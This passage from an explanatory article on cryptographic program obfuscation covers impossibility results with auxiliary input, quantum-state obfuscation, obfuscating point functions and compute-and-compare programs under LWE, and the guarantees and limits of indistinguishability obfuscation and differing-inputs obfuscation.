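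For dependent auxiliary input, the proof replaces the program z with a ciphertext. It uses witness encryption, which can be built from iO and encrypts a message to a puzzle. Anyone with a solution to the puzzle can decrypt the message, but nobody can if the puzzle has no solution. Here the message is b, and the puzzle is to find a program of at most 100,000 bits that gives the right outputs on the list. Alice holds a solution. If the outputs were replaced with random bits, there would almost certainly be no solution and b would stay hidden, and Sam can't tell this case from the real one.

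The bit b can be any yes-or-no fact about the program that Sam can't learn from queries, including a bit of its key. Alice then learns that fact.

Independent auxiliary input means that z cannot depend on C. Bitansky and colleagues let z be an obfuscated program that takes any program of at most 100,000 bits, runs it on the whole list and applies a pseudorandom function G to the outputs. Alice feeds in her code and gets G(Y), where Y is C's outputs on the list. To see why Sam can't compute G(Y), suppose again that Y were random. Then no program of the permitted length would produce Y, so z would never have to compute G(Y). We could remove the means of computing it without changing what z does. iO guarantees that nobody would notice the change, and afterwards z's code would no longer determine G(Y).

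These theorems apply to natural programs but assume an unnatural auxiliary input. For a bank's login token, that input would be a ciphertext that anyone with the token's code could decrypt, and nobody is likely to publish one. The code needn't reveal the token's key by itself; it only lets its holder decrypt what someone else prepared.

The original definition requires a simulator to exist for every attacker, but it doesn't provide a way to find the simulator. Somebody could therefore break an obfuscated program in practice without anyone learning how to break the mathematical assumption behind it. A stronger definition requires one universal simulator that works for every attacker, given the attacker's code. Bitansky and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to security with auxiliary input, essentially because an attacker's code can contain the auxiliary input. So under the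 stronger definition, the same natural functions are impossible to obfuscate even if the attacker receives no separate auxiliary input.

I think it is fair to call that definition the more sensible one, but it is a choice.

 Under the original definition, without auxiliary input, none of these results shows that ordinary pseudorandom functions are impossible to obfuscate.

### Quantum states instead of code

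Alice's attack on circuits needs gates that she can copy into her queries. With quantum computing, the vendor might be able to withhold them by giving her a quantum state and a public procedure that uses the state to run the program. Quantum states are hard to inspect because measuring one generally disturbs it.

Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020), in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*, proved that obfuscating a classical program as a quantum state fails too. The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations, is hard for quantum computers. An earlier attempt by Alagic and Fefferman had met two obstacles. Alice would have to run a quantum procedure on encrypted data, which the original Hom can't do for her. She would also have to run the program many times, and the first run might use up the state.

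By 2020 cryptographers knew how to run quantum computations on encrypted data without the key, so Alice can do this step herself and the program doesn't need Hom. The second obstacle disappears because an ordinary program has one definite output for each input, so Alice can copy the output and run the procedure backward to restore the state. Only the encrypted run may permanently damage the state, so she leaves it until last. Before that run, she gets from the program a small, separately obfuscated checker that recognizes an encryption of β, and she uses it after the run.

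The proof also covers obfuscators with unlimited computing time. With dependent auxiliary input, quantum states can't protect even programs as simple as C, which gives a secret reply to one password. Alagic and colleagues note that their result doesn't affect iO, and they leave open whether quantum states can protect some programs that ordinary code can't.

*Quantum State Obfuscation from Classical Oracles* (2024) lists several positive results, including one for a broad class of quantum circuits, but that one assumes an ideal black box that everyone can query. Barak and colleagues describe an imaginary box of this kind, an oracle that issues a random-looking ticket for each program and runs the program for anyone who presents the ticket. With this oracle, VBB obfuscation of circuits is possible, because Alice now holds a ticket instead of gates, and Hom can't process the call to the oracle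 for her. In practice the oracle would have to be something like a server or a tamper-proof chip, so the attacker would no longer have the whole program.

### Properties that are easy to decide from code

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what a program computes. Barak and colleagues also asked whether a similar theorem holds for circuits and efficient algorithms.

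A literal translation fails because whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input is a nontrivial property, yet anyone can decide it by running the circuit once. Running the circuit doesn't require looking at its gates, so Barak and colleagues count a property as trivial if queries are enough to decide it efficiently. They conjecture that every property of a circuit's function that is easy to decide from the circuit is trivial in this sense.

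They also considered a version in which the algorithm only has to be right on circuits of a certain kind, but this is false if one-way functions exist. The counterexample uses circuits that compute the same function as some member of the unobfuscatable family, and the task is to decide whether the first bit of γ is 1. Alice can do this from any such circuit by recovering the source, while Sam can do barely better than guessing.

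This doesn't refute the conjecture for all circuits. Outside the family, Alice's procedure may return different answers for two circuits that compute the same function, so it doesn't decide a property of the function. The full conjecture was still open in 2017, when Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues studied it in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* under the name Black-Box Hypothesis.

Proving the hypothesis would be extremely hard, because it implies the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could solve circuit satisfiability, the problem of telling from a circuit's gates whether any input makes it output 1. Queries can't settle this efficiently, since the circuit might output 1 on only one input out of 2^128. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is easy. As evidence, they show that certain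 kinds of counterexample would yield unexpectedly fast ways to solve it.

The known cases where code reveals more than queries depend on the attacker knowing something about the program in advance. Attackers often do. For example, someone who buys a program that signs certificates knows its purpose.

### No method for all programs

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program. Some programs can still be obfuscated, such as those that compute functions learnable from queries.

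Barak and colleagues call the virtual black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscators "inherently flawed", and say that any positive result must abandon it or at least be reconciled with the unobfuscatable family. That conclusion concerns tools that accept any program. It leaves open whether obfuscation is possible for a restricted class that still contains useful programs, which they also ask. Alagic and colleagues interpret their quantum result in the same way. They call their unobfuscatable circuits somewhat contrived, and say that the main implication is for the class of all efficient circuits.

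A vendor whose tool accepts any program can't truthfully claim that its output is as secure as a black box. Someone who wants to hide one specific function may still succeed, but they need an argument about that function, which should account for whatever else the recipient is likely to have. The theorem is of limited use to an attacker, because Alice's method works on programs that contain something like D but not on a login token that only computes codes.

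In 2014 Bitansky and colleagues wrote that cryptographers still didn't understand well which programs VBB obfuscation can protect. Barak and colleagues had suggested looking for classes of programs defined by what they do or how their code is written, since limits on computing power exclude too much. Most of the exceptions found so far are programs, such as password checkers, that give the same output on almost every input.

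## Which programs can be hidden after all?

Login systems can store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that scrambles its input and is hard to invert. When someone types a password, the system hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the password file gets only hashes.

A program that checks a password this way is an obfuscated point function. A point function outputs 1 on one secret input α and 0 on every other input. In *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (2004), Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai proved that hashing meets the VBB definition if the hash function is a random oracle R, a public table of truly random values. The program stores r = R(α), and on input x it outputs 1 if R(x) = r. For a 128-bit password, R has 256-bit outputs, so the chance that any wrong password has the same hash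 as α is below 2^128 × 2^−256 = 2^−128.

The proof shows how Sam, who can only query the password check, can match anything Alice does with the code. He picks a random 256-bit string r, puts it into a fake program and runs Alice's attack on that. Whenever the attack looks up a guess in R, Sam submits the guess to the password check. He returns r if the check accepts the guess and a fresh random string if not. The attack runs exactly as it would on the real program, where r is also a random string with no visible connection to α until someone looks up α.

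### Replacing the random oracle

Real systems use a concrete hash function, and the proof doesn't automatically apply to it. In *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997), Canetti asked what the function would have to achieve. For example, if a newspaper prints a puzzle with a short string that lets readers check their solution, the string should help them no more than phoning an editor who answers only "right" or "wrong".

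A one-way function isn't enough to hide a stored password, because it can be hard to invert and still reveal half the bits of its input. Any fixed function f also reveals something, since f(x) is a fact about x. For example, if two programs store the same hash, Alice, who can read the code, can see that they accept the same password, while Sam, who can only run the programs, can't.

Canetti therefore makes the hash random, so that hashing the same input twice gives different results. In one of his schemes, the newspaper picks a random number r and publishes a = r² and b = a^h(x), both modulo a large prime, where x is the solution and h is an ordinary hash function. A reader checks a guess x′ by testing whether a^h(x′) equals b. The security proof needs strong versions of the Diffie-Hellman assumption, which concerns powers of this kind. Canetti notes that BSD Unix used a similar idea in its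 password file, adding a random "salt" to each password.

Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, used the more general assumption that there is an easily computed one-to-one function that no polynomial-size circuit can invert on more than a polynomial number of inputs. This is much stronger than ordinary one-wayness, which allows the attacker to succeed on any negligible fraction of inputs. Wee shows that something like this assumption is unavoidable, but doesn't claim that it is reasonable. Suppose somebody could solve circuit satisfiability noticeably faster than by trying every input. Given an obfuscated password check, they could learn the first bit of the password by fixing the first input bit at 1 and testing whether any input still makes the check output 1.

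### Six digits and 128 bits

As with the four-digit PIN, Alice can still guess passwords. If her computer can check a million guesses a second, she will find a six-digit code within a second. Trying all 128-bit strings would take about 10^25 years at that speed, and about 10^19 years at a trillion guesses a second. A salt doesn't protect the six-digit code, since Alice can read the salt in the program.

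The vendor can choose a slow hash function. If each check takes a full second, trying all six-digit codes takes up to 11.6 days on one computer, but less than 17 minutes on a thousand. Honest users also have to wait a second each time they log in.

Several weak passwords can make a strong one, but only if the program checks them together. Lynn and colleagues describe a document behind five passwords, each of which the attacker has narrowed down to 10,000 possibilities. If the program confirms each password separately, the attacker needs at most 50,000 guesses. If it reacts only to the right combination, the attacker may need up to 10^20 guesses, which would take about three million years at a million guesses a second.

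A password check can also release a message. In the scheme of Lynn and colleagues, one part of the hash checks the password and the rest masks the message. Canetti and Dakdouk point out in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* that this amounts to encryption that still gives meaningful protection with a weak key, because learning anything about the message requires finding the key by exhaustive search.

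Lynn and colleagues build whole systems of access rights from such messages. For example, a building might have 100 rooms, each containing a document and up to five doors, with a separate password for every door. A visitor should see only the rooms they can reach. The obfuscated program consists of up to 500 locked messages, one per door. Each message contains the next room's document and a random key, and the doors in that room require this key as well as their own passwords. The program stays small even when the number of possible routes is enormous.

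Obfuscating each part of a program does not guarantee that the whole is obfuscated. One layer of threshold gates can be learned from queries and is therefore easy to obfuscate, but if factoring is hard, a fixed number of layers is enough to compute the unobfuscatable family. Each new class of programs therefore needs its own proof.

### Patterns with wildcards

A pattern requires certain values in some positions of the input and allows anything in the others, which are called wildcards. For example, 1?0? matches 1000, 1001, 1100 and 1101. Logicians call such a test a conjunction, because it requires the first bit to be 1 *and* the third to be 0. An obfuscated version should hide both the required values and the positions of the wildcards.

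If the pattern has few fixed positions, anyone who can run the program can learn it. Suppose it has 64 positions and only ten are fixed. One random input in 1,024 matches, so Sam soon finds one. He then flips its bits one at a time. If the input still matches after a flip, that position is a wildcard. Otherwise, the original bit was required. After 64 queries, he knows the whole pattern. With 128 fixed positions holding random values, he would need around 2^128 tries to find the first match.

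Cryptographers have found several ways to protect long patterns. *Obfuscating Conjunctions under Entropic Ring LWE*, by Brakerski, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, relies on a nonstandard variant of LWE. *A Simple Obfuscation Scheme for Pattern-Matching with Wildcards*, by Bishop, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2018), gives a much simpler method. The obfuscated pattern consists of two elements of a mathematical group for each position, or 512 for a 256-bit pattern. The proof covers only attackers who combine these elements with the group operation and ignore how a computer represents them. *Obfuscating simple functionalities from knowledge assumptions*, by Beullens and Wee (2019), improves the scheme and replaces this restriction with a new assumption about such groups.

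### Inputs that nobody can find

Point functions and long patterns are evasive. *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, 2013) defines a family of circuits as evasive if, for every fixed input, a random member of the family outputs 0 with overwhelming probability. Sam could therefore do without his box and assume that every answer is 0.

Obfuscating a program can be useful even if only some users can find an input that it accepts. The program must work correctly for the owner of a password, who can make it output 1, and be secure against everyone else, who will only ever see it output 0.

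A program can be evasive and still be impossible to obfuscate. C#D, the first counterexample Barak and his co-authors gave in 2001, is evasive, since Sam's queries almost always return only zeros. C#D is an ordinary program rather than a circuit. For circuits, Barak, Bitansky and colleagues showed that no obfuscator can protect all evasive functions against attackers with auxiliary input. Cryptographers therefore had to find out which evasive functions they could protect.

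### Compute, then compare

In 2017, two teams independently showed how to obfuscate a large class of programs, called compute-and-compare programs. Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, and Goyal, Koppula and Waters, in *Lockable Obfuscation*, gave essentially the same construction. A compute-and-compare program contains a function f, a secret value y (which Goyal and colleagues call the lock value) and a message m. On input x, it outputs m if f(x) equals y and rejects the input otherwise. The function f can be any polynomial-time computation, and the obfuscation hides f as well as y and m.

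A password check is the simplest case, where f returns its input unchanged. For a pattern with wildcards, f returns the bits in the fixed positions and y contains the required values.

Fingerprints need a more complicated f, because two scans of the same finger rarely agree exactly. A "secure sketch" is a string that lets anyone with a close enough scan recover the original. The sketch alone doesn't completely reveal the original, but it may reveal sensitive details. Wichs and Zirdelis put the sketch inside f, which uses it to correct the new scan before comparing the result with y. This hides the sketch too.

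Goyal and colleagues use compute-and-compare programs to hide who may read an encrypted email. Some encryption schemes attach a readable description to the email, such as its sender and subject, that determines which keys can decrypt it. To hide the description, the sender picks a random y, encrypts y under the description, and sends an obfuscated program instead of the email. The program tries to decrypt y with the recipient's key and releases the email if it succeeds. Without a suitable key, nobody can tell the encryption of y from an encryption of zeros, so the program hides both the description and the email.

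The guarantee for compute-and-compare programs assumes that LWE is hard. It requires a simulator S that receives only the sizes of f, its inputs, its outputs and the message. S produces a dummy program, and no efficient attacker can tell

(O(f, y, m), z) from (S(sizes), z),

where z is any auxiliary input that the attacker has. S doesn't need to query the program. The real code therefore reveals nothing beyond these sizes, not even whether any input unlocks the message.

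This holds only if y is sufficiently unpredictable to someone who knows f, m and z. For example, if f returned y on every input, the real program would always release its message, and a dummy built from sizes alone couldn't imitate that. Goyal and colleagues choose y at random, independently of f. Wichs and Zirdelis also allow a y with enough "pseudo-entropy", meaning that it looks random enough to efficient observers. With an additional assumption, y may be determined by f, as long as it is infeasible to compute.

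This condition explains why the guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. Both programs in that proof, C and D, are compute-and-compare programs, at least if D accepts only programs up to a certain size and running time. C's lock value is α and its message is β, while D's lock value is β. An obfuscator can protect C alone or D alone.

If Alice has both C and D, D counts as auxiliary input when we ask whether C is safe. Then α must be unpredictable even to someone who knows β and has D. It isn't, because that person can write a program that outputs β only if the first bit of its input is 1. Running D on this program reveals the first bit of α, and 127 similar programs reveal the rest.

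### How the matrices cancel

The construction first turns f into a set of branching programs, one for each bit of its output. A branching program works like a board game with five squares in every column. The player starts on a fixed square in the first column. At each step, one input bit determines which of two sets of arrows the player follows to the next column. The player's final square determines the output bit.

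The obfuscator assigns a random-looking matrix A to every square. For each step and each value of the input bit, it picks a secret matrix U with small entries and publishes another small matrix M such that

A_from · M ≈ U · A_to

for all five arrows at once. The two sides differ by a little random noise. To find such an M, the obfuscator needs secret information about the matrices A, which it doesn't publish.

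The user gets the A of the starting square and follows the arrows, without seeing them, by multiplying that A by the M for each input bit in turn. The result is approximately the product of all the U's times the A of the final square. It doesn't reveal which square that is, because under LWE a secret times a known matrix, plus noise, looks random.

The program still has to recognize y. All the branching programs use the same U's, so their results contain the same secret product. The obfuscator chooses the matrices in the last column so that those for the bits of y add up to zero. The user adds the results of all the branching programs. If f(x) = y, the matrices cancel and only noise remains. Otherwise the sum consists of large, random-looking numbers.

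Here is a toy version with single numbers instead of matrices, calculated modulo 1009. The secret y is 101, and the numbers in the last column are:

| Output bit | Number for 0 | Number for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 412 | 377 |
| Second | 158 | 903 |
| Third | 640 | 474 |

The numbers for 101 are 377, 158 and 474, which add up to 1009, or zero modulo 1009. Suppose the secret product is 5 and the noise is 2, −1 and 1. On an input with f(x) = 101, the user gets 878, 789 and 353, which add up to 2 modulo 1009. On an input with f(x) = 100, the last number is 174 instead, and the sum is 832 modulo 1009.

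The security proof works backward from the last column. Certain matrices must add up to zero, which could reveal y, but they still look completely random if y has more unpredictable bits than one of these matrices has bits. *Lecture 9* (Srinivasan and Liu, 2025) goes through the remaining steps. Once the last column is random, LWE makes the right-hand side of the last step's equation look random, so the proof can replace that step's M's with random small matrices. It repeats this for each earlier step until the program consists only of random matrices unrelated to f or y.

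This basic version needs a very long y and works only for functions with reasonably short branching programs. Wichs and Zirdelis remove the first limit by stretching both f(x) and y with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random string into a long random-looking one. To remove the second, they publish f in encrypted form. The user applies Gentry's discovery to compute an encryption of f(x) without the key, then enters it into a small obfuscated program that decrypts it and compares the result with y. Only this decryption needs a reasonably short branching program.

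The matrices are large. For a branching program with 1,000 steps, the paper's parameters require a modulus of more than 10,000 bits, and the number of rows in each matrix grows in proportion to that length.

### Programs that answer ordinary questions

A compute-and-compare program can perform any efficient computation f, but it outputs only whether the result equals a target value y. If f calculates taxes, the user learns whether they owe exactly y, but not the amount if they don't. Hiding the program also requires y to be unpredictable, and most tax bills are too easy to guess.

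Barak's email program doesn't fit either. It prints a different text for each email that contains "Foosball table", while a compute-and-compare program can release only one fixed message. It also isn't evasive, because his colleague can easily find inputs that it accepts among the emails people send her.

Programs that are learnable from queries do return outputs on ordinary inputs. Lynn and colleagues prove that combining a learnable function with an obfuscatable one gives a program that is also obfuscatable. For example, a vendor could combine a password check with a currency converter that multiplies by a fixed rate. The obfuscation would protect the password but not the rate.

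Most software worth protecting is neither learnable nor evasive. Encryption and signing programs give new, unpredictable answers to ordinary inputs, so the proofs for evasive programs don't apply to them. Auxiliary input can also make them impossible to protect. A vendor could still attach a compute-and-compare program to a larger one, as a locked feature or a hidden trigger. Someone with the code couldn't tell the attached part from a dummy that never unlocks anything, but they could delete it.

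## What does indistinguishability obfuscation guarantee?

Encryption and signing programs need a definition of obfuscation that some obfuscator might meet for every program. Barak and colleagues proposed one in the same 2001 paper that ruled out VBB. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, keeps the first two conditions of the VBB definition, on function and size, but changes the third. For every polynomial-time attacker A there is a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function,

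|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

Both probabilities describe the behavior of Alice, who gets an obfuscated version of one of the two circuits and tries to tell which one it is. Sam, who can only query, is not involved. Some later versions of the definition, such as the one in *On Extractability Obfuscation* by Boyle, Chung and Pass, also give Alice both original circuits.

Waters and Sahai (2013), in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, give the example of the formulas a(b + c) and ab + ac. As circuits, these are "a AND (b OR c)", with two gates, and "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)", with three. Both output 1 on the inputs 101, 110 and 111, and 0 on the other five. Once an idle gate brings the first circuit up to three gates, iO has to hide which of the two the programmer wrote. It doesn't have to hide the difference between the first circuit and "(a AND b) OR c", because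 anyone can tell those apart by running them on 001.

The definition does protect the credit card number in a comment. In a circuit, the number could sit in gates that don't affect the output. Replacing it with another number changes neither the size nor the function, so Alice can't tell which number the original contained. But changing the password in a password check changes the function, and the definition doesn't directly cover pairs of circuits that compute different functions.

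### Why the impossibility proof doesn't apply

The same gap is why the impossibility proof doesn't apply to iO. In that proof, Alice tells C#D from Z#D, but these two programs give different answers on the secret input α, so iO doesn't guarantee that their obfuscations look alike. The unobfuscatable family doesn't rule out iO either. Alice can recover the source from any equivalent circuit, but she recovers the same source from any two circuits for the same function, so she can't use it to tell which one was obfuscated.

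Barak and colleagues also show that iO exists if the obfuscator's running time is unlimited. Their obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size as C, in alphabetical order of their descriptions, and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size produce exactly the same output, so Alice can't tell which one was obfuscated, even with unlimited computing power. But for a circuit with a 1,000-bit description and 128-bit inputs, the search might go through 2^1000 descriptions and compare each circuit with C on up to 2^128 inputs.

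If P equaled NP, this search would be fast and one-way functions would not exist. Efficient iO could therefore exist without one-way functions, which most of cryptography requires, so cryptographers who build things from iO usually assume one-way functions as well. An efficient VBB obfuscator, by contrast, would itself provide a one-way function.

### As good as any rival

iO guarantees that equivalent circuits look alike after obfuscation, and Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient iO hides at least as much as any other obfuscator could. This makes the guarantee relevant to most people who obfuscate a program, even though they have only one version of it and want to hide a secret.

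Suppose a rival obfuscator O′ turns a circuit C of 1,000 gates into one of a million gates and hides some secret bit of C. Adding 999,000 idle gates to C gives a circuit Pad(C) that has the same size as O′(C) and computes the same function, so nobody can tell O(Pad(C)) from O(O′(C)). If Alice could guess the secret bit from O(Pad(C)) with a probability of 60%, she could also guess it from O(O′(C)) with a probability of almost exactly 60%. Anyone who holds O′(C) could then apply O to it, run Alice's attack, and guess the bit just as well, which contradicts the assumption that O′ hides it.

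The proof doesn't depend on how O′ works. *Program Obfuscation II*, a set of lecture notes, applies it to a rival obfuscator that somebody might discover in the future. The person using iO only has to add enough padding to match the size of the rival's output. O must be efficient because the attack on the rival includes running O, but O′ can be arbitrarily slow.

This does help with the password check. If LWE is hard, compute-and-compare obfuscators hide an unpredictable password. iO applied to a sufficiently padded password check must therefore hide it too, even if nobody runs the compute-and-compare obfuscator.

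Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum turned this property into a definition in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007). Their definition again uses a simulator, but the simulator receives a circuit's code instead of black-box access. For every attacker there must be a simulator such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and compute the same function, the attacker's output on O(C₁) is indistinguishable from the simulator's output on C₂. Anything an attacker learns from the obfuscated program could therefore have been learned from any other program of that size for the same function.

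For efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation and iO are equivalent. If O is best-possible, Alice's results on O(C₁) and on O(C₂) both match what the simulator gets from C₂, so they match each other. Conversely, if O is an efficient iO, the simulator can obfuscate C₂ itself and run Alice's attack on the result.

The slow obfuscator that searches through all circuits is secure even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that a fast obfuscator almost certainly can't be this secure, even if it only has to handle simple logical formulas. They compare the obfuscation of any formula with that of a formula of the same size that is always false. If no input makes the first formula true, the two formulas compute the same function, so obfuscating them gives nearly identical possible results and probabilities. If some input makes it true, the two obfuscations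 can never be the same.

Deciding whether a formula can be true would then reduce to telling nearly identical distributions from ones that don't overlap. Complexity theorists have good reasons to think this is an easier kind of problem. If it weren't, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of problem classes that starts with P and NP, would collapse to its second level, which few of them expect. So efficient iO has to depend on problems that are merely infeasible for Alice to solve.

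### What iO may reveal

"Best possible" obfuscation can still be worthless, because if every program for a function reveals a secret, the obfuscated program reveals it too. iO therefore hides nothing about the source of programs in the unobfuscatable family, and it does not protect the key of the contrived signature scheme that adds SK ⊕ γ to each signature.

Whether iO protects a particular secret depends on whether some equivalent program of the padded size hides it, and there is no general way to determine this. The owner of a signing program can't tell from the definition whether the key is safe, and testing the obfuscated program against known attacks can show only that those attacks fail.

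iO can even work against a vendor. Suppose a vendor marks each buyer's copy without changing what the program computes, and keeps a secret key for reading the marks. Barak and colleagues prove that a buyer with an efficient iO can remove such a mark by obfuscating the marked copy. The result looks like an obfuscation of the original program padded to the same size. The vendor's reading algorithm almost never finds a mark in an unmarked program, so it almost never finds one here either. If it did, it would tell two obfuscations apart that should be indistinguishable. This argument fails if the mark changes the program's answer on a secret input. In that case the vendor might use obfuscation to hide the change.

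### Proofs by puncturing

Diffie and Hellman wanted to publish an encryption program with the key inside. iO can make this work, but not with the obvious program, which takes a message m and a random string r and outputs r together with f_K(r) ⊕ m, where f is a pseudorandom function with key K. That program is insecure under any obfuscator, because someone who intercepts a ciphertext can run it on the same r and a message of all zeros. This gives them f_K(r), which they can XOR with the second part of the ciphertext to recover the message.

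Waters and Sahai found a version that works. The program first stretches r with a pseudorandom generator G, say from 128 to 256 bits, and then outputs

y = G(r) and f_K(y) ⊕ m.

An eavesdropper sees y, but would need r to make the program use the same mask again. The owner of K can decrypt by computing f_K(y).

iO doesn't promise to hide K, since a program with another key computes a different function. The proof instead removes the one value that Alice needs, f_K(y\*), where y\* is the string in the ciphertext she wants to read. For this it uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. From the key K, one can make a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input, where the value still looks random to anyone who holds the punctured key.

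A well-known way of building pseudorandom functions makes this easy. A generator stretches the key into two strings, one for each value of the first input bit, then stretches each of these into two more for the second bit, and so on. The string reached after the last input bit is the output. Giving out the strings for the branches 0, 11 and 100 punctures a function of three bits at 101. These strings produce the outputs for four, two and one inputs respectively, which covers every input except 101.

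*Program Obfuscation II* presents the proof as a chain of small changes to the published program and the ciphertext:

1. Replace K in the program with a key punctured at y\*, and store the value f_K(y\*) separately for the case y = y\*. The program computes the same function as before, so iO hides the change.
2. Replace y\*, which was G(r\*) for some random r\*, with a truly random 256-bit string. The security of G hides this.
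3. Delete the stored value, and let the program output an error if y = y\*. G has at most 2^128 different outputs, so a random 256-bit string is one of them with a probability of at most 2^−128. Almost certainly, the program can never reach the case y = y\*. It therefore still computes the same function, and iO hides the change.
4. The program now contains only the punctured key, so f_K(y\*) looks random to Alice. Replace the masked message in the ciphertext with a random string.

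After the four changes, the ciphertext doesn't depend on the message. Alice can't notice any of the changes, so she can't have learned anything about the message from the real ciphertext either. The punctured program exists only in the proof, and nobody publishes it.

The proof also establishes a weaker guarantee than VBB would. Alice can't decrypt, so she can't compute K, but the code might still reveal some of K's bits. This guarantee is enough for encryption because the designers built the cipher around iO, but a vendor with an existing program and key doesn't get the same assurance. Waters and Sahai used the technique to build short signatures and several other standard tools from iO and one-way functions, and they proposed iO as a hub for most of cryptography.

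### When the chain gets too long

The chain between two programs becomes astronomically long when they differ on a huge number of inputs, because the proof has to change the answers one at a time. This happens with the program that computes on encrypted bits for strangers using a decryption key inside it. To prove that it doesn't reveal the key, one would like to replace it with a program that always encrypts 0 and doesn't contain the key, but the two programs give different answers on too many inputs.

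If each ciphertext has 1,000 bits, there are 2^2000 possible pairs. Alice's chance of noticing each change must be far below 2^−2000, or the chances could add up to a substantial total. Stronger assumptions and longer keys can make her chance that small for iO and the pseudorandom function, but not for ordinary encryption, because Alice can always encrypt a 0 herself and check whether the result equals the ciphertext she was given. If that ciphertext also encrypts 0, the two match with probability at least 2^−1000 on average. Longer ciphertexts don't help, because the number of pairs grows faster than the chance of a match shrinks.

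*Program Obfuscation II* solves this with an encryption scheme that has a second kind of public key. This key looks like the normal kind but produces exactly the same distribution of ciphertexts for 0 and for 1, so Alice has no chance of noticing the change from one to the other under it. According to the notes, iO and one-way functions alone aren't enough, at least for the usual kinds of construction.

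### Programs that differ where nobody can look

Barak and colleagues also proposed a stronger definition, differing-inputs obfuscation, which would avoid many of these chains. It requires that if Alice can tell the obfuscations of two circuits apart, somebody can efficiently find an input on which the circuits differ. If finding such an input is infeasible, the obfuscations must look alike, even if the circuits compute different functions. Every differing-inputs obfuscator is also an iO, because equivalent circuits have no differing input to find.

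Boyle and colleagues studied a slightly weaker form, which they called extractability obfuscation. In their version, the algorithm that finds the input may read the code of both original programs. They show that if the algorithm may only query those programs, no obfuscator can meet the definition for all programs.

They also prove that iO already provides this stronger guarantee when the two circuits differ on only polynomially many inputs. Suppose C₀ and C₁ have 128-bit inputs and differ only on x\*, and Alice can tell their obfuscations apart. A third circuit behaves like C₀ on the first half of all inputs and like C₁ on the second half. It computes the same function as one of the originals, depending on which half contains x\*. Alice can't tell its obfuscation from that original's, but she can tell it from the other's, so running her attack many times reveals which half contains x\*. Halving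 the remaining inputs this way 128 times leaves only x\*.

If the circuits differ on several inputs, Alice's success may be split between the halves. Say her probabilities of answering 1 for C₀ and C₁ differ by 10 percentage points and the circuits differ on five inputs, or two points per input. If two of these inputs are in the first half and three in the second, her success must be at least four points on the first half or six on the second, since otherwise the total would be below ten. So at least one half keeps at least two points per differing input. The search follows every half on which her success stays large enough and drops halves without differing inputs because her success there is negligible. With 2^64 differing inputs, the share per input would be too small to measure.

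This theorem covers some hidden behaviors. Let f be a one-way function that never gives the same output for two inputs, and let v = f(x\*) for a random x\*. A vendor could ship a program that does something special when its input x satisfies f(x) = v. This program differs from the ordinary one on only one input, and nobody can find that input even with the source of both. So under iO, nobody can tell whether a copy contains the trigger, provided the vendor pads the ordinary program to the same size. The trigger can be built into any program, so the result covers more than a locked part attached to the outside. The holder may still be able to disable the trigger without finding it.

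### The evidence against the general version

Vendors might prefer a trigger that accepts any command with their digital signature. The programs with and without this trigger then differ on every validly signed message, which is far too many inputs for the theorem of Boyle and colleagues to apply. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues, uses programs of this kind to argue that differing-inputs obfuscation probably can't work in general.

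The circuits C₀ and C₁ both contain a public key for checking signatures. C₀ always outputs 0, while C₁ outputs 1 on a message with a valid signature and 0 on everything else. To find an input on which they differ, Alice would have to forge a signature. But she also has auxiliary input, an obfuscated program that contains the signing key. This program takes any circuit up to a certain size, hashes its description, signs the hash, runs the circuit on the hash and signature, and outputs the resulting bit. Alice feeds it her obfuscated circuit and gets 0 if it is C₀ and 1 if it is C₁. The original impossibility proof uses the same trick.

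The argument works only if the auxiliary program doesn't give Alice a signature. She could submit circuits that each output one bit of the signature they receive, but different circuits have different hashes. Each circuit therefore gets a signature on a different message, and she learns at most one bit of each signature. Garg and colleagues prove that Alice can't produce a valid signature just by querying the program. They can't prove that this remains true when she has its obfuscated code, so they conjecture that some obfuscator can keep this particular program secure.

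Either this conjecture is false or general differing-inputs obfuscation with auxiliary input doesn't exist. Garg and colleagues favor the conjecture, partly because it is easier to test. Anyone who breaks it for a given obfuscator can prove the break by producing a signature, while there is no comparable test for a claimed attack on differing-inputs obfuscation. They call the general notion "implausible" rather than impossible. I think that's fair, since the conjecture is a much weaker assumption than the notion it would refute.

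Their argument doesn't extend to attackers without auxiliary input, but this exception may matter little. Garg and colleagues knew of no application that could work without auxiliary input, and Boyle and Pass, in *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input*, note that most uses of such assumptions must allow for it.

iO itself is unaffected, because C₀ and C₁ compute different functions. Individual uses of differing-inputs obfuscation may also be safe, since an attacker will rarely come across an obfuscated program with the right signing key inside. A vendor who wants a trigger that responds to any signed command can still hope that obfuscation will hide it, but iO doesn't promise that.

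## Can indistinguishability obfuscation be built and run?

Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001, but nobody had a plausible way to build an efficient iO obfuscator until Sanjam Garg and five co-authors published the first candidate in 2013. Their construction turns a program into a long product of matrices and then hides the matrices' entries.

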